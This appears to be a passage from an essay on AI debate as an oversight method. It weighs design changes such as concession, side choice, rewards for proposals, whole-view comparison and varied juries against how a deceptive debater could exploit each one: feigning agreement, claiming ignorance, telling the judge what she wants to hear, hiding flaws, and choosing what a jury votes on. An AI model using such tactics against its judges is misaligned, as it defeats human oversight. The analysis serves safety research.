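She still has to decide about the gambler, and she can't do that from the comparison alone. A debater free to word its own answer might also have offered the fuller view from the start, so the example is a stronger objection to giving debaters a fixed pair of answers than to having them oppose each other.

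### Changes to the design

Several changes would meet some of Moulton's objections, but each gives a deceptive system a new opportunity.

**Allowing concession.** The original design already lets a debater concede, but a debater that does so loses. Askell describes two systems advising someone on which bicycle to buy. If one points out that the bicycle it recommends is easier to ride on the local hills, and the buyer cares about that most, the other should concede. Jiang and colleagues go further and let a system change its answer without losing.

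This would let systems learn from each other, but it would also let two dishonest systems pretend to agree. The judge in that experiment accepted almost every answer the systems agreed on. Jiang and colleagues call for safeguards against such errors. A fresh system could attack each agreement before the judge accepts it, though it might share the other systems' mistakes.

If a debater can win by admitting ignorance, a system could avoid a true answer that conflicts with its goals by claiming that nobody knows it. Irving also acknowledges that his proposal assumes we can safely postpone certain ethical decisions.

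If systems can choose their side, they can defend what they believe, which makes them more persuasive, and two systems that agree don't have to pretend to disagree. But a deceptive system would choose whatever the judge wants to hear. Hiding information about the judge would help, since models rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about her. Irving doubts that this is a lasting solution, because if a method is safe only when people hide information from strong systems, he says, perhaps they shouldn't use it.

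A judge could give credit for repairing the other side's view or for proposing a new one. This would directly address Moulton's complaint about refutation, but rewarding ideas for being interesting gives systems a reason to produce interesting but unsound ones. Longer proposals also make it easier for a dishonest system to hide a flaw. The judge could withhold credit until an opponent had attacked the proposal, but this would protect her only against flaws that the opponent could find and she could recognise.

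Comparing whole positions is closest to what Moulton wanted, and AI debate already allows it. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about the best holiday can take two steps if the judge can compare two destinations directly. Comparing two moral outlooks is much harder. The judge has to form an overall impression, which a deceptive system could manipulate by choosing what to emphasise. The opponent can easily point to a bad passage but may struggle to show that a hundred reasonable passages together give a misleading picture. It seems safer to let the judge compare whole views first and then have the systems dispute particular claims, although this takes longer.

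**Using varied juries.** Jurors with different backgrounds are less likely to share an assumption, so a debater has more reason to question it. Some evidence suggests that AI models could fill some of the places on such a jury. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that AI judges playing people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding human judges. But those debates were about factual claims, and an AI playing a Marxist may not notice what a Marxist would.

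Juries can also contradict themselves, as Irving points out. Suppose three jurors vote on whether a system can predict what people would want on reflection, and on whether it should follow those wishes if it can. The first juror says yes to both. The second thinks the system can predict the wishes but shouldn't follow them. The third thinks it should follow them if it could predict them, but doesn't think it can. Each premise wins two to one, but only the first juror accepts the conclusion that the system should follow those wishes, so the conclusion loses two to one.

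A deceptive debater could therefore get either result by choosing whether the jury votes on the premises or the conclusion. Developers could prevent this by setting the question in advance. But someone would have to write that question, and in the invented debate the wording excluded the fuller answers that Alice and Bob gave later.
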